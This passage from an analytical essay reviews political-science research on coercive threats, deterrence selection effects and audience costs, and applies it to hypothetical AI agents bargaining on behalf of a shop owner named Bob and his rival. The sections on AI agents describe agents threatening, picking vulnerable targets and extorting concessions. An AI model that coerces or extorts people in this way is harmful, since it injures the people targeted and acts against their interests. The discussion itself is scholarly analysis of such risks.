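Threateners also choose how much to demand. In the threat game, a target that sees a 60% chance of losing 10 units would give up anything worth less than 6 to avoid it. With the same ability and willingness to do harm, a threatener could demand 5 and succeed or demand 8 and fail. If threateners demand more from targets they consider weak, their success rate against those targets will be lower than the targets' weakness would suggest.

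Some of the easiest successes happen without an explicit threat. If Bob hears that his rival has ruined two other shops, he may leave town before receiving any message. Sechser counts only explicit demands, and thinks that leaving out implicit ones is a smaller problem for compellence than for deterrence, because it is hard to hint at a demand for a specific action. That is a fair point about hints, but a target may also guess what a powerful neighbour wants and offer it before being asked. Private threats may also be missing, because more than 90% of Sechser's episodes are documented in a news source of the time, and a government that yields to a private threat has good reason to keep that out of the newspapers.

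Other threats in the record were meant to be refused. In July 1914, Austrian leaders hoped that Serbia would reject their harsh ultimatum and give them a public justification for war. Threats made as pretexts lower the recorded success rate and raise the execution rate. Bluffs lower the execution rate, and also the success rate if targets recognize them as bluffs. Sechser's dataset probably contains both, and if so, it cannot give the exact success or execution rate of sincere threats.

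### Which cases count as deterrence

A dispute over deterrence in the late 1980s and early 1990s centred on selection effects. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett collected crises in which one state threatened another and a third state, the defender, threatened to fight on the target's behalf. They judged that the defender's threat had worked in 34 of their 58 crises, which matches the 59% deterrence rate that Sechser later compared with his own. Lebow and Stein (1990), in *Deterrence*, re-examined most of these cases, accepted only ten as genuine encounters of this kind, and found at most two successes among them.

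Both pairs of researchers used nearly the same definition of success, in which a defender's threat works if the attacker was considering an attack or some other forbidden move and held back because of the threat. They disagreed about how to determine the attacker's intentions. Huth and Russett relied on visible behaviour, such as public statements and troop movements. Lebow and Stein wanted documents and historical context, since governments move troops for many reasons. Lebow and Stein dropped the 1911 crisis over Morocco, for example, because they found that Germany had never seriously considered attacking France.

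Lebow and Stein also moved some cases into a different category. For example, they treated Syria's halting of its attack on Jordan in 1970 as a success for American and Israeli compellence. Sechser disputes that American pressure stopped the Syrian tanks. Scholars also disagree about the Berlin blockade of 1948, which Huth and Russett coded as a success for American deterrence and others had coded as a failure.

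Huth and Russett agreed that intentions matter, but objected that Lebow and Stein had no fixed rules for inferring them. A researcher who already knows that no attack took place may too easily conclude that nobody had planned one. Neither visible behaviour nor documents provide a clearly better standard, because a bluff can look like a plan and interpreting documents requires much more judgement.

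Fearon argued that better coding would not settle the matter, because both sides had overlooked how crises begin. His argument runs as follows:

1. A state that starts a crisis and then retreats pays a penalty, so a state that cares little about the issue will not start one if it expects the defender to fight.
2. If a state starts a crisis despite expecting resistance, it probably cares a great deal about the issue.
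3. The defender knows this and has little reason to bluff against such an opponent, so any threat it does make is probably sincere.
4. The attacker took that threat into account before it began, so even a believable threat is unlikely to stop it.
5. If the attacker expected no resistance, it may only be hoping for an easy gain. The defender is then more tempted to bluff, but even a doubtful threat may be enough to make the attacker stop.

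Across many crises, the more credible threats should therefore fail more often, even though making a threat more credible in any single crisis would still make it more likely to work. Lebow and Stein kept only cases in which both sides' threats seemed sincere, and this argument implies that deterrence is most likely to fail in those cases.

Fearon compares two crises that Germany entered with different expectations. In 1903 it was using gunboats to make Venezuela pay its debts, and its diplomats thought American resistance highly unlikely. President Theodore Roosevelt then concentrated naval forces in the Caribbean and issued veiled warnings. Germany accepted arbitration, although historians still disagree about whether the American actions were a credible threat. In July 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, thought Russia about as likely to fight as to stand aside,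 and encouraged Austria anyway. Russian military preparations soon convinced Berlin that Russia would fight, but did not stop the war.

Britain's part in the 1914 crisis also fits the argument. German leaders had thought Britain less likely to intervene than Russia. When Britain sent a serious warning on 29 July, Bethmann twice urged restraint on Austria, even though German leaders still doubted Britain's intentions until it declared war on 4 August. The British signal was less convincing than the Russian one but had more effect on German policy, though it came too late.

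This evidence is suggestive at best, because Fearon chose the comparisons himself and ten cases are too few to establish a general pattern. Lebow and Stein instead attributed the failures to leaders with strong motives to challenge others, who misread or ignore warnings. That would also make deterrence fail most often against highly motivated opponents. Fearon's account has the advantage of explaining why the failures should be concentrated among credible threats without assuming that leaders reason badly.

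We also can't conclude from Lebow and Stein's count that deterrent threats almost never work. Suppose a defender threatens war but also makes its ally give up some territory, and the attacker accepts. The attacker might have got much more without the threat. Fearon thinks such a threat can reasonably count as a success, and points out that the traditional theory of deterrence gives no way to determine how small the concession must be for the threat to count.

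Later researchers built these complications into their tests. Fearon's *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (1994) had already derived a testable prediction from the argument. Potential attackers know before a crisis that a defender allied with the threatened state may fight, so alliances should be associated with failed deterrence in the recorded cases. Danilovic (2001), in *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence*, collected new data for 1895 to 1985 and added compromise as a third outcome. After correcting for selection, Danilovic found that alliances predicted behaviour more reliably than earlier work had assumed. Compromise was the only outcome strongly associated with the balance of power, a pattern that a simple count of successes and failures would miss. Signorino and Tarar (2006) found that many factors can make deterrence more likely to succeed over part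 of their range and less likely over another, which the standard regressions in earlier studies could not detect.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose there are 100 disputes in which a stronger party wants something from a weaker one and could hurt it. In 60 of them, the weaker party expects to lose and gives way before anyone makes a threat. The other 40 produce explicit threats, of which 16 succeed. A researcher who counts only explicit threats will report a success rate of 40%, but coercive pressure worked in 76% of the disputes, including the 60 settled without a threat.

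Now suppose that the weaker parties become worse at predicting when they will lose. Only 30 still give way without an explicit threat. The other 30 wait for one, after which 24 comply and 6 refuse. In both versions, assume that threateners carry out half of the threats that targets refuse.

| | Good predictions | Poor predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Settled silently | 60 | 30 |
| Explicit threats | 40 | 70 |
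| Threats that succeed | 16 | 40 |
| Recorded success rate | 40% | 57% |
| Disputes in which pressure worked | 76% | 70% |
| Threats executed | 12 | 15 |

The recorded success rate rises from 40% to 57%, even though pressure works less often and threateners carry out more threats. Someone who saw only the recorded rates would conclude that threats had become more effective.

The record can also omit the hardest cases. Suppose there are another 50 disputes in which the stronger party never makes a threat because it correctly expects a refusal. With good predictions, pressure then worked in 76 of 150 disputes, or 51%. The recorded rate is lower than this overall rate because so many parties give way silently, but it could be higher if more of the missing cases were like these 50. The 41% success rate for military threats could therefore overestimate or underestimate how often coercive pressure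 works between states.

### Applying the rates to AI agents

A statistical correction needs some information about the disputes that never became threats. Political scientists increasingly use selection models, which jointly estimate how cases enter a dataset and how they end. In *Strategy and Selection in International Relations*, Signorino (2002) examined how these relate to models of strategic behaviour. Fearon thought researchers should study the decision to start a crisis and the response to a threat as two steps in one process, rather than treat selection only as a bias to be removed.

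The same approach is necessary for AI agents. The 41% rate would be a good guide to the chances of Bob's rival only if the rival chose its targets much as governments did and made demands about as large relative to the harm it threatened. Bob would also have to be as good as governments at recognising disputes it couldn't win and withdrawing before the rival made a threat.

All of this could easily be different for AI agents. An agent that can message every shop in town for almost nothing doesn't need to pick out vulnerable owners. Its success rate could be far below 41%, even if the average shop owner gives in as readily as the average government would. A more careful agent might threaten only the owners it was nearly sure would comply. It would usually succeed and have few threats to carry out, but might still extract a great deal from its victims.

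The record is also harder to apply when a capability is new. Downes and Glaser distinguish nuclear threats that a target could foresee when it entered a crisis from those that came as a surprise. A foreseeable threat has already influenced the decision to enter, so the balance of nuclear capabilities should matter less afterwards. When the threat is a surprise, a large advantage in the ability to do harm should make the target more likely to comply. An AI agent would be in this second situation if it discovered halfway through a negotiation that its counterpart could revoke its access to a shared tool. Most of the states in Sechser's data had a much better idea of what the other side could do to them.

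Experiments avoid part of the problem because researchers can decide at random which agent makes a threat and what it demands, then measure how the threat changes the target's behaviour. This provides better evidence about cause and effect than the historical record. But researchers cannot use it to predict how often deployed agents will make threats, or how often those threats will succeed, because deployed agents or their principals will choose the targets and the demands.

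Companies that run many agents could collect some of the missing information. Besides threats and responses, they could record disputes in which one agent withdrew a request or accepted worse terms without being threatened. Historians can seldom reconstruct such cases for governments, but the logs of software agents may make them fairly easy to find.

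## Why stronger threateners do not succeed more often

Stronger states have not succeeded more often when threatening other states, although one would expect the ability to do more harm at less risk to help them. Among Sechser's 210 compellent threats, threateners that outspent the target militarily won full compliance in 36.2% of cases, while the others did so in 59.6%. Nuclear-armed states that threatened targets without nuclear weapons succeeded in 18.2% of cases, compared with 45.8% for all other threats.

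| Threatener | Threats | Full compliance | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outspent the target on arms | 163 | 59 | 36.2% |
| Did not outspend the target | 47 | 28 | 59.6% |
| Had nuclear weapons when the target had none | 33 | 6 | 18.2% |
| Had no such nuclear advantage | 177 | 81 | 45.8% |

If strength were unrelated to success, the chance of a gap this large would be less than 1 in 200 in each case. But this calculation assumes that the threats were independent, and some clearly were not. Sechser and Fuhrmann's *Standoffs* lists 41 failures by nuclear-armed threateners, counting each member of a coalition separately. Twelve of these come from five joint threats, and another six from South Africa's attempts to make its neighbours stop supporting African National Congress rebels. Threateners that outspent their targets account for 59 of the 87 successes because they made more than three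 quarters of the threats.

### Whether strength hurts or merely fails to help

These comparisons relate success to one factor at a time, and Sechser warned that they are no substitute for models that include several. The two groups may differ in other ways. For instance, a state with a smaller army has good reason to make a threat only when it expects the target to give in, and this selection effect would raise its success rate.

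Sechser and Fuhrmann ran such models for nuclear weapons. They controlled for the balance of conventional forces, past conflict between the two states, what the dispute was about, and whether the threatener had mobilised or displayed its forces. They also defined success more strictly, as full compliance without any use of force. With these factors held constant, a threatener's estimated chance of success was 41% without nuclear weapons and 29% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Against targets that had no nuclear weapons, the estimates were 40% and 24%. The conclusion stayed the same when they counted warheads, accepted partial compliance or limited force, or left out threats made before 1945. They concluded only that nuclear weapons do not make threats more effective, not that they make threats fail.

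Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal reported in 2009 that states with nuclear superiority win crises more often. Sechser and Fuhrmann replied that the crisis data are the wrong data for studying coercive threats, because about 85% of the observations contain none. In 1964, for example, Belgian paratroopers used American aircraft to rescue hostages in Congo, and the Soviet Union publicly denounced the operation. The crisis data record this as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although the United States had demanded nothing from the Soviet Union. The reply is convincing for explicit threats, but nuclear superiority might still help in crises where nobody states a demand. Matt Kroenig, who argues that nuclear superiority gives states an advantage in crisis bargaining, later criticised Sechser and Fuhrmann's work in an online symposium.

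Nuclear weapons may also be a special case. They are poorly suited to taking territory or freeing hostages, and few targets expect a state to use them to enforce a modest demand, because the backlash would be so great. Of the six successes in the table, Sechser thinks only the Soviet threat against France in 1956 plausibly invoked them. These limits may explain why a nuclear arsenal adds so little to a threat, but they do not explain why states with larger military budgets did no better with ordinary forces. The remaining explanations apply to strength of any kind.

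### Larger demands

In *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, Sechser argues that strong threateners fail more often because they ask for more. In his model, which builds on Fearon's, the threatener demands a share of something worth 1 that the target owns. If the target refuses, they fight over all of it. If the threatener knew exactly how much the target would lose by fighting, it would demand the largest share the target would accept. Every demand would then succeed, and a stronger threatener would get more.

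Demands start to fail when the threatener cannot tell whether the target is "tough" or "weak". A tough target loses less by fighting than a weak one. Suppose the threatener has an even chance of winning and would lose 0.2 by fighting, while a tough target would lose 0.1 and a weak one 0.2. Both kinds of target would accept a demand of 0.6, but only a weak one would accept 0.7. The threatener does better with the larger demand if the chance that the target is tough is below 25%.

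Now suppose the threatener becomes stronger. It would win 60% of the time and lose only 0.1 by fighting, while the target's losses rise to 0.15 if it is tough and 0.3 if it is weak. The safe demand is now 0.75 and the risky one 0.9, and the risky demand is better if fewer than 37.5% of targets are tough. If 30% are tough, the weaker threatener makes the safe demand, always succeeds and gets 0.6. The stronger one makes the risky demand and gets more on average, 0.78, even though it succeeds only 70% of the time.

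Stalin's demands on Finland in 1939 fit this account. Soviet negotiators spent months trying to find out how much Finland would give up, and once pointed to a map and asked repeatedly about a single island. Stalin softened some demands and had several chances to accept a Finnish counteroffer, but he expected an easy victory and moved little from his original position.

The wider evidence is less favourable to this explanation. Sechser and Fuhrmann found that 51% of nuclear-armed states' demands concerned territory or leadership, the issues that states usually care about most, against 72% of other states' demands. Several of the nuclear-armed states' failures were over things that the target could have given up with little material loss, such as the crew of the USS Pueblo, an American ship that North Korea seized in 1968. But the category of a demand is a crude measure of its size. Giving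 up a small island may be easier than abandoning an ally, and releasing hostages can humiliate a government even if it loses nothing else. A better test would compare what the target would lose by complying with what it would lose by fighting. Sechser's dataset records neither, so the explanation is sound in theory but has little direct support so far.

### Fear of the next demand

Strong states usually threaten much weaker ones, and the weaker ones often refuse. Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, attributes this to the reputation a target gets by giving in. Yielding easily shows that the threatener can demand more next time, so refusing may be worthwhile even if it leads to a fight the target will probably lose. In the example above, a weak target facing the weaker threatener would accept a demand of 0.7 in a single dispute. If it expects another dispute that matters half as much, it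 would accept at most 0.65.

This fear alone should not make threats fail, because a threatener that understood the fear could ask for 0.65, or demand 0.7 and offer something in return. Sechser's argument therefore also depends on military strength making threateners more likely to underestimate how much the target's reputation would suffer. They then offer too little to make up for it, and the target refuses.

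There is good evidence that targets think about later disputes. *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining* (Sechser 2018) examined more than 200 threats and found that targets gave in more readily when they had less reason to expect future challenges. An earlier study by Sechser, summarised by Cebul and colleagues, found that targets resisted more if the threatener was close by, had been aggressive towards them before, or could project its power over long distances. Resistance rose even though these factors could also make a threat more believable and so encourage targets to comply. But Sechser acknowledged that the earlier data could not prove what targets feared. Even if targets do worry about later demands, that does not show that strong threateners misjudge this worry more than weak ones do, as Goliath's curse requires.

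### Threats that targets believe and still refuse

Credibility is the target's expectation that it will suffer the threatened harm if it refuses, and assurance is its expectation that if it complies, it will escape that harm and face no further demands.

A target can believe a threat completely and still have reason to refuse the demand. Bob loses 5 if he leaves the market and 10 if his rival runs the negative advertisements. Suppose he is certain that the advertisements will run if he stays, but thinks there is a 60% chance that they will run even if he leaves. He then loses 11 on average by leaving and 10 by staying. The prospect of further demands also adds to his expected loss from complying.

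Cebul and colleagues argue that strength makes a threat more credible but weakens the assurance that no further demands will follow, because a party that would win a fight has more reason to make another demand. This resembles Sechser's account of Goliath's curse, in which the target refuses because it hopes to discourage later demands. Cebul and colleagues argue instead that the target expects those demands whatever it does, so it gains nothing by giving in.

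Few ransomware victims can doubt the threat. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the concluding chapter of a book on coercing states to give up nuclear weapons programmes, describes the WannaCry attack of May 2017. Hackers linked to North Korea encrypted files on 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 to release them. The harm had already begun, but the hackers gave their victims little reason to think paying would end it. After a week, about 300 victims had paid, just over 0.1%. Others may have had backups or not needed the files, so distrust probably does not explain every refusal.

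Cebul and colleagues tested the role of assurance directly in March 2018, in a survey experiment with a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans. Respondents imagined advising the American government in 2025, when China demands that the United States recognize its claim to islands that Japan administers. China says it wants peaceful relations but threatens to put pressure on American forces in the region if the United States refuses. The researchers randomly varied which country was militarily stronger in the region and whether China had kept a 2020 agreement with Vietnam about other islands or had since pressed Vietnam for more.

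Respondents rated how likely China was to challenge the American military presence if the United States refused the demand, and if it gave in. They then chose one of four responses, from accepting the demand to rejecting it at all costs. The table shows how far each change moved the average answer. A positive number in the assurance column means more trust in China's restraint.

| Change in the scenario | Belief in the threat (5-point scale) | Belief in the assurance (5-point scale) | Willingness to resist (4-point scale) |
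|---|---|---|---|
| China is stronger than the United States | +0.40 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| China kept its agreement with Vietnam | No detectable effect | +0.34 | −0.29 |

A record of restraint made respondents about 13% less willing to resist and did not make the threat less believable. The effects were modest, and China's record accounted for less than 2% of the variation in willingness to resist. Political leaders might respond differently, because Cebul and colleagues think leaders are more likely than the public to consider what an opponent will do later.

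The experiment supports the claim that strength weakens assurances, but it does not reproduce the pattern in the historical record, because respondents resisted a stronger China less. Strength raised the credibility of China's threat more than it lowered the credibility of its assurance. The typical respondent thought China only as likely as not to carry out its threat, so strength could make the threat much more believable. Cebul and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that if everyone already believes a threatener, more strength might mainly damage its assurances.

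Historical cases show more specifically how assurances fail. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* identifies three ways:

- **The threatener ties one punishment to several demands.** South Africa refused to sign the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1970s and 1980s because its leaders expected sanctions to continue until it also gave up apartheid.
- **Someone else may punish the target anyway.** Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 after Israel had decided, for the time being, against air strikes of its own.
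- **A concession may reveal something that leads to new demands.** Libya was willing to give up its weapons programmes in 2003 after Britain and the United States had privately shown how much they already knew about them.

The Libyan case also helps to separate this explanation from Goliath's curse. Learning what his opponents knew made a difference to Muammar Qaddafi, which makes sense if he feared that confessing would give them new reasons to attack. If he had mainly feared looking easy to coerce, it should have made little difference.

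The same chapter attributes the outbreak of the Pacific War partly to a failed assurance. The United States supplied about 80% of Japan's oil and cut it off in 1941. Japan offered significant concessions in late August, and Franklin Roosevelt responded by adding two conditions. In November, when Japan's negotiator was ready to comply, the United States added ten more demands. Japanese leaders came to believe that no concession would end the embargo. Such cases are weaker evidence of cause than the experiment because historians choose and interpret them knowing how they ended, but they involve real leaders with a great deal to lose.

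### How a stronger agent could bind itself

Assurance would also be a problem between AI agents of very unequal capability. Suppose the agent working for Bob's rival can outspend Bob, follow him into any other market and produce a new advertising campaign in seconds. Bob's agent would have little doubt that the rival could carry out its threat, but also little reason to expect only one demand, since a second would take the rival almost no effort.

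Some of the remedies from diplomacy would be easy to copy. The rival's agent could threaten a separate harm for each demand, so that each concession removes a specific threat. It could show that the deal also covers any other agents its principal runs. It could tell Bob what it already knows about his business, so that he need not worry about what a concession would reveal. But none of these steps would stop the rival from breaking its promises later.

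*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use advanced AI to threaten their survival, so that they do not start a war to prevent it from gaining the technology. The paper does not discuss AI agents bargaining with each other, but much of its analysis still applies, because in both settings the stronger party has to make a promise that it will later be strong enough to break.

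They show that spending money up front to look peaceful proves very little. A state that plans to exploit its advantage gains even more from being trusted than a restrained state does, so it would spend just as much. A penalty can work if it applies only when the state breaks its promise and is at least as large as the gain from breaking it. If the rival could collect another 5 units from Bob with a second demand, it would have to lose more than 5 for making one, and more still if it could keep making demands.

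Patell and Guest point out two reasons such a penalty is hard to set. A penalty that looks large today may seem trivial to a party that later becomes far richer or more powerful. The party's intentions may also change, as when a new government takes office. An AI agent's intentions could change faster than a government's, since its principal can give it new instructions or replace the underlying model at any time.

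One of their more speculative proposals is escrow, in which the stronger party hands assets to an independent third party and loses them if it breaks its promise. This works only while the third party holds the assets, because the stronger party could attack after getting them back. They therefore suggest that the United States could place AI chips in a country it does not control and keep using them remotely, knowing that the host could seize or destroy them. In Bob's case, the operator of an online marketplace could hold a deposit from his rival and pay it to Bob if the advertisements appeared or another demand arrived.

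The stronger party could instead give up its ability to do the harm, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. For example, the rival's agent might surrender the only account it could use to buy advertising. Bob would have to be sure that the agent had no other account and that the rival would not deploy a new agent without the restriction. Patell and Guest expect similar difficulties with AI systems that help build their own successors.

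Assurances do not have to be perfect. Patell and Guest think it would be very hard to reassure a state that was certain that the United States would gain overwhelming power and that it wanted to use it, but much easier to reassure one that was unsure. Similarly, Bob may sensibly leave even if he thinks the advertisements might run anyway.

A rival whose promises Bob can trust is also a more effective extortionist. More targets would give in and fewer threats would end in wasteful harm, but threats would become more profitable, so there would probably be more of them. The restraint that Patell and Guest describe avoids this problem because the weaker side does not have to concede anything to obtain it. A marketplace that took deposits from powerful agents would protect Bob better if an agent lost its deposit for making any threat, not only for making a second one.

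## Audience costs and the price of backing down in public

As the threat game illustrates, a target may not believe a threat unless the threatener would suffer some penalty for backing down. When onlookers impose that penalty, political scientists call it an audience cost. Democratic leaders may face audience costs because voters watch what they do and can remove them from office. AI agents might seem well suited to audience costs, since their messages usually leave a written record.

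### Fearon's argument

Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis as a public contest in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. His argument runs as follows:

1. A leader who escalates in public and then retreats pays a penalty at home, on top of whatever the country loses by giving up the disputed issue.
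2. The penalty grows as the confrontation goes on.
3. The opposing government knows about the penalty.
4. A leader who does not intend to fight will avoid running up a large penalty, so one who keeps escalating probably does intend to fight.
5. Once the penalty exceeds the loss from fighting, the leader will fight rather than retreat, whatever the original intention was.

Escalating in public can therefore reveal determination a leader already had, or create determination the leader lacked. If both leaders pass the point of no return before either learns that the other has done so, they may fight over something neither thought worth a war.

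Fearon concluded that the side with the stronger domestic audience, such as a democracy facing a dictatorship, is always less likely to back down. Visible military strength has no direct effect in the model once a crisis has begun, because both governments considered it beforehand. This is consistent with the finding that stronger threateners do not succeed more often.

### Tied hands and sunk costs

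In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways to make a threat more convincing. Leaders tie their hands by creating a cost they will bear only if they fail to follow through, such as an audience cost. They sink costs by spending money up front that they cannot recover whatever happens, for example by mobilising troops.

Suppose Bob's rival can either accept a penalty of 3 units for backing down or spend 3 units on some expensive gesture before Bob replies. With the payoffs of the illustrative threat game, the rival's results are:

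| What happens | No signal | Tied hands | Sunk cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob complies | +5 | +5 | +2 |
| Bob refuses, rival executes | −2 | −2 | −5 |
| Bob refuses, rival backs down | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Rival's better choice after a refusal | Back down | Back down would now lose more, so execute | Back down |

A penalty just above 2 is enough only if it is certain. If onlookers notice only half of all retreats, the penalty has to exceed 4. If they notice one in ten, it has to exceed 20, which is four times what the rival stands to gain from Bob. Committing itself publicly also creates a new risk for the rival, which now loses 2 instead of nothing if Bob refuses anyway.

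The money spent on the gesture is gone either way, so it doesn't change the choice the rival faces if Bob refuses to leave. Bob can still learn something from the gesture if a serious rival would pay more for his departure than a bluffer would. Suppose his leaving is worth 8 to a serious rival and 5 to a bluffer, and that spending 6 would convince him. The serious rival would come out 2 ahead and the bluffer 1 behind, so only the serious rival would spend the money, and doing so would use up three quarters of its gain.

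Real signals usually combine the two. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) notes that mobilising troops costs money, attracts an audience and also raises the chance of winning, which makes fighting more attractive. Something similar would happen if Bob's rival paid for the advertisements in advance with no refund. Running them would then cost nothing more, so even a tiny penalty for backing down would make the rival go ahead.

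Quek adds two further kinds of cost. Installment costs come due later whatever happens, like the upkeep of a foreign military base. Reducible costs come at the start, but the sender can recover them by following through. In his experiments, sunk, installment and tied-hands costs made a signal more credible than a costless one only when they were high. Reducible costs helped even when they were low. A penalty slightly above 2 might therefore bind Bob's rival without convincing Bob.

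### Whether the public punishes retreat

Audience costs are hard to observe in real crises, and some researchers have called them the "dark matter" of political science. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, 2018) describes the usual reason, which is that leaders would anticipate a penalty large enough to see and never back down, so nobody would see it imposed.

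Survey experiments avoid this problem. In 2007 the political scientist Michael Tomz published experiments that asked Americans about a hypothetical president. Some read that the president had stayed out of a crisis, and others that the president had threatened force and then backed down. Snyder and Borghard report in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011) that Tomz found high audience costs even after accounting for respondents' policy views. Respondents who disapproved of the empty threat tended to mention the president's inconsistency, damaged credibility or incompetence.

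Later surveys found the same reaction elsewhere. *Audience Costs Among the British Public* surveyed 2,235 people and found audience costs of varying size in the United Kingdom. In *Is There a Trump Effect?*, Evers, Fisher and Schaaf (2019) asked whether the result would hold despite the partisanship around President Trump. Earlier studies had consistently found that people, whichever party they support, disapprove of leaders who endanger the country's credibility.

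It is less clear what respondents are punishing. In *Decomposing Audience Costs*, Kertzer and Brutger (2016) argue that people may object to a leader's inconsistency or to the threat of force itself. They call the second penalty a belligerence cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of people approve of a president who stays out, 50% of one who threatens and follows through, and 40% of one who threatens and retreats. The apparent audience cost is the 20-point gap between staying out and retreating, but only 10 of those points depend on the retreat. The president loses the other 10 by making the threat and cannot recover them by carrying it out, so they work like a sunk cost and give the president no added reason to follow through.

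For tariff threats, belligerence seems to account for the whole penalty. *Trade Rage Audience Costs and International Trade* describes an experiment in which a president threatened to raise tariffs and then either imposed them or backed down. Americans disapproved of the threat but generally supported backing down, apparently because they did not want to pay for the tariffs as consumers. Backing down improved the president's standing with the public, so the audience made the threat less believable. This result is especially relevant to AI agents because the advertising threat against Bob is more like an economic threat than a military one.

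Other critics question whether the surveys measure concern for the country's reputation. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) objects that the scenarios in earlier experiments mix this concern with other reasons for disapproval. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) argues that people dislike inconsistent politicians in every area of policy, so a survey about a leader who says one thing and does another is bound to pick up that dislike. Fearon's argument can hold despite this objection, because a penalty for backing down constrains a leader whatever the voters' motive.

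A more serious doubt is how much of the penalty would remain outside a survey. Snyder and Borghard point out that a survey makes the broken threat much more noticeable than news coverage might. They also cite experiments by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, in which audience costs were much smaller when the president could blame the retreat on new information. Leaders can nearly always find such information. The surveys are good evidence that people disapprove of empty threats when they notice them and hear no excuse, but weak evidence that this disapproval would do a leader much political harm.

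### Whether leaders and targets act on it

Snyder and Borghard looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 in which a democracy threatened an authoritarian state. They chose cases that should have favoured the theory, with clear ultimatums, displays of force or public talk of national honour, but found hardly any evidence that audience costs affected what happened. They found no case in which a public opposed military action and then punished its leader for failing to carry out a threat, which would have been the most convincing evidence.

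Where audience costs did seem to matter, the public had wanted a hard line before the leader said anything. In 1898 Britain and France confronted each other over Fashoda, on the Nile, and the British government published its uncompromising diplomatic correspondence. Observers thought this had made it hard for the government to retreat. But the public was already furious with France, and hard-liners in the cabinet were pressing the more flexible prime minister, Lord Salisbury. A retreat would have been unpopular even if the government had published nothing.

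Leaders also avoid the binding threats that the theory requires. Snyder and Borghard cite a study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who found no threat that committed a leader to anything new. Leaders preferred to warn of unspecified "grave consequences", and those who issued unambiguous ultimatums had almost always already decided to fight. Sechser likewise found that compellent threats rarely set an explicit deadline. Reiter (2025), in *Introduction: Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, extends the point to alliances, troop deployments and nuclear strategy, and argues that states avoid binding themselves because they fear being unable to stay out of the wrong war.

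The public does not always punish a retreat either. The 1956 Suez crisis had the clearest ultimatum of Snyder and Borghard's cases, yet they conclude that the public did not punish the government that backed down. The Reagan administration dropped a threat against Nicaragua after learning that the Soviet Union was not sending it MiG fighters. They classify the Iran hostage crisis as a retreat that the public did punish, although such punishment may reflect anger at the policy rather than at the broken threat.

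Targets would have to study the threatener's domestic politics and conclude that voters would punish a retreat. Snyder and Borghard doubt that dictators do this, because people tend to see an opponent as more united than it is and to explain its behaviour by its character instead of its constraints. *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* (2023) reports that some researchers expect private threats to be at least as credible as public ones. Most surveys have questioned the threatener's own public, and researchers have only recently adapted Tomz's design to ask people in the target state whether they expect the threatening leader to suffer for retreating. Even if public threats prove more convincing, targets might be thinking of the leader's standing with other governments rather than with voters.

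The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in 2012. He examined a dozen great-power crises and, according to the encyclopedia article *Audience cost*, found no evidence of audience costs in them.

Defenders of the theory reply that leaders who would face a heavy penalty for backing down avoid making threats they might have to abandon, so case studies will miss the penalties that matter most. Snyder and Borghard answer that leaders sometimes do back down, and that historians can observe what happens to them. Both points have some force. Leaders who hedge their threats presumably expect to suffer if caught bluffing, as Fearon assumed. But a leader who always hedges gains no bargaining advantage from the penalty. The historical evidence is therefore stronger against the claim that audience costs explain who wins crises than against the claim that they exist.

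### Whether it shows in outcomes

If audience costs give democracies an advantage, their threats should work more often. Several statistical studies reported such an advantage, but they relied on the lists of disputes and crises that contain few explicit threats. In *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012), Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser turned to Sechser's 210 compellent threats and found democracies no more successful than other states. The simple comparisons in Sechser's data are:

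| Threats | Number | Full compliance | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic threatener | 65 | 26 | 40.0% |
| Other threatener | 145 | 61 | 42.1% |
| Show of force after the threat | 162 | 81 | 50.0% |
| No show of force | 48 | 6 | 12.5% |

Splitting the other threateners into autocracies (42.3% success rate) and mixed regimes (41.0%) doesn't change the result. But there are too few cases to rule out a modest democratic advantage. A rough 95% confidence interval puts the success rate of democracies between 16 points below and 12 points above that of other states.

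Success rates could also be equal even if democracies' threats were more credible, because democracies might, like stronger threateners, demand more and so fail as often as other states. Some dictators may face audience costs too, if they answer to generals or party officials who can remove them. The comparison is strong evidence against a large and general democratic advantage, but it cannot show that audience costs are zero.

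Shows of force, such as mobilising troops, are much more clearly associated with success. Mobilising is the standard example of a sunk cost, and Sechser suggests that the contrast with the result for democracies is a reason to doubt that tying hands works better than sinking costs.

The contrast does not prove that the shows of force caused the successes. Suppose determined threateners always mobilise and succeed half the time, half-hearted ones never mobilise and succeed one time in eight, and targets can tell them apart by other means. The data would then look the same even if mobilising had no effect. Governments may also mobilise mainly when they have a nearby army and a demand that the target can meet, both of which could help a threat succeed.

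The data may also be distorted in the opposite direction. If a target gives in immediately, the threatener has no reason to mobilise, so some of the easiest successes should appear among the threats without a show of force. Only 6 of those 48 threats succeeded, so either such successes are rare or they are missing from the record.

Even if shows of force cause success, the reason may be that the troops are in position to attack rather than that the threatener has spent money. Evidence on nuclear deterrence favours tying hands. Between 1950 and 2000, formal alliances with nuclear states seem to have deterred attacks, while stationing nuclear weapons on an ally's territory had no detectable additional effect. The safest reading of Sechser's comparison is that targets respond more to preparations for carrying out a threat than to the threatener's political system, though the reason is unclear.

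### Who would penalise an AI agent for backing down

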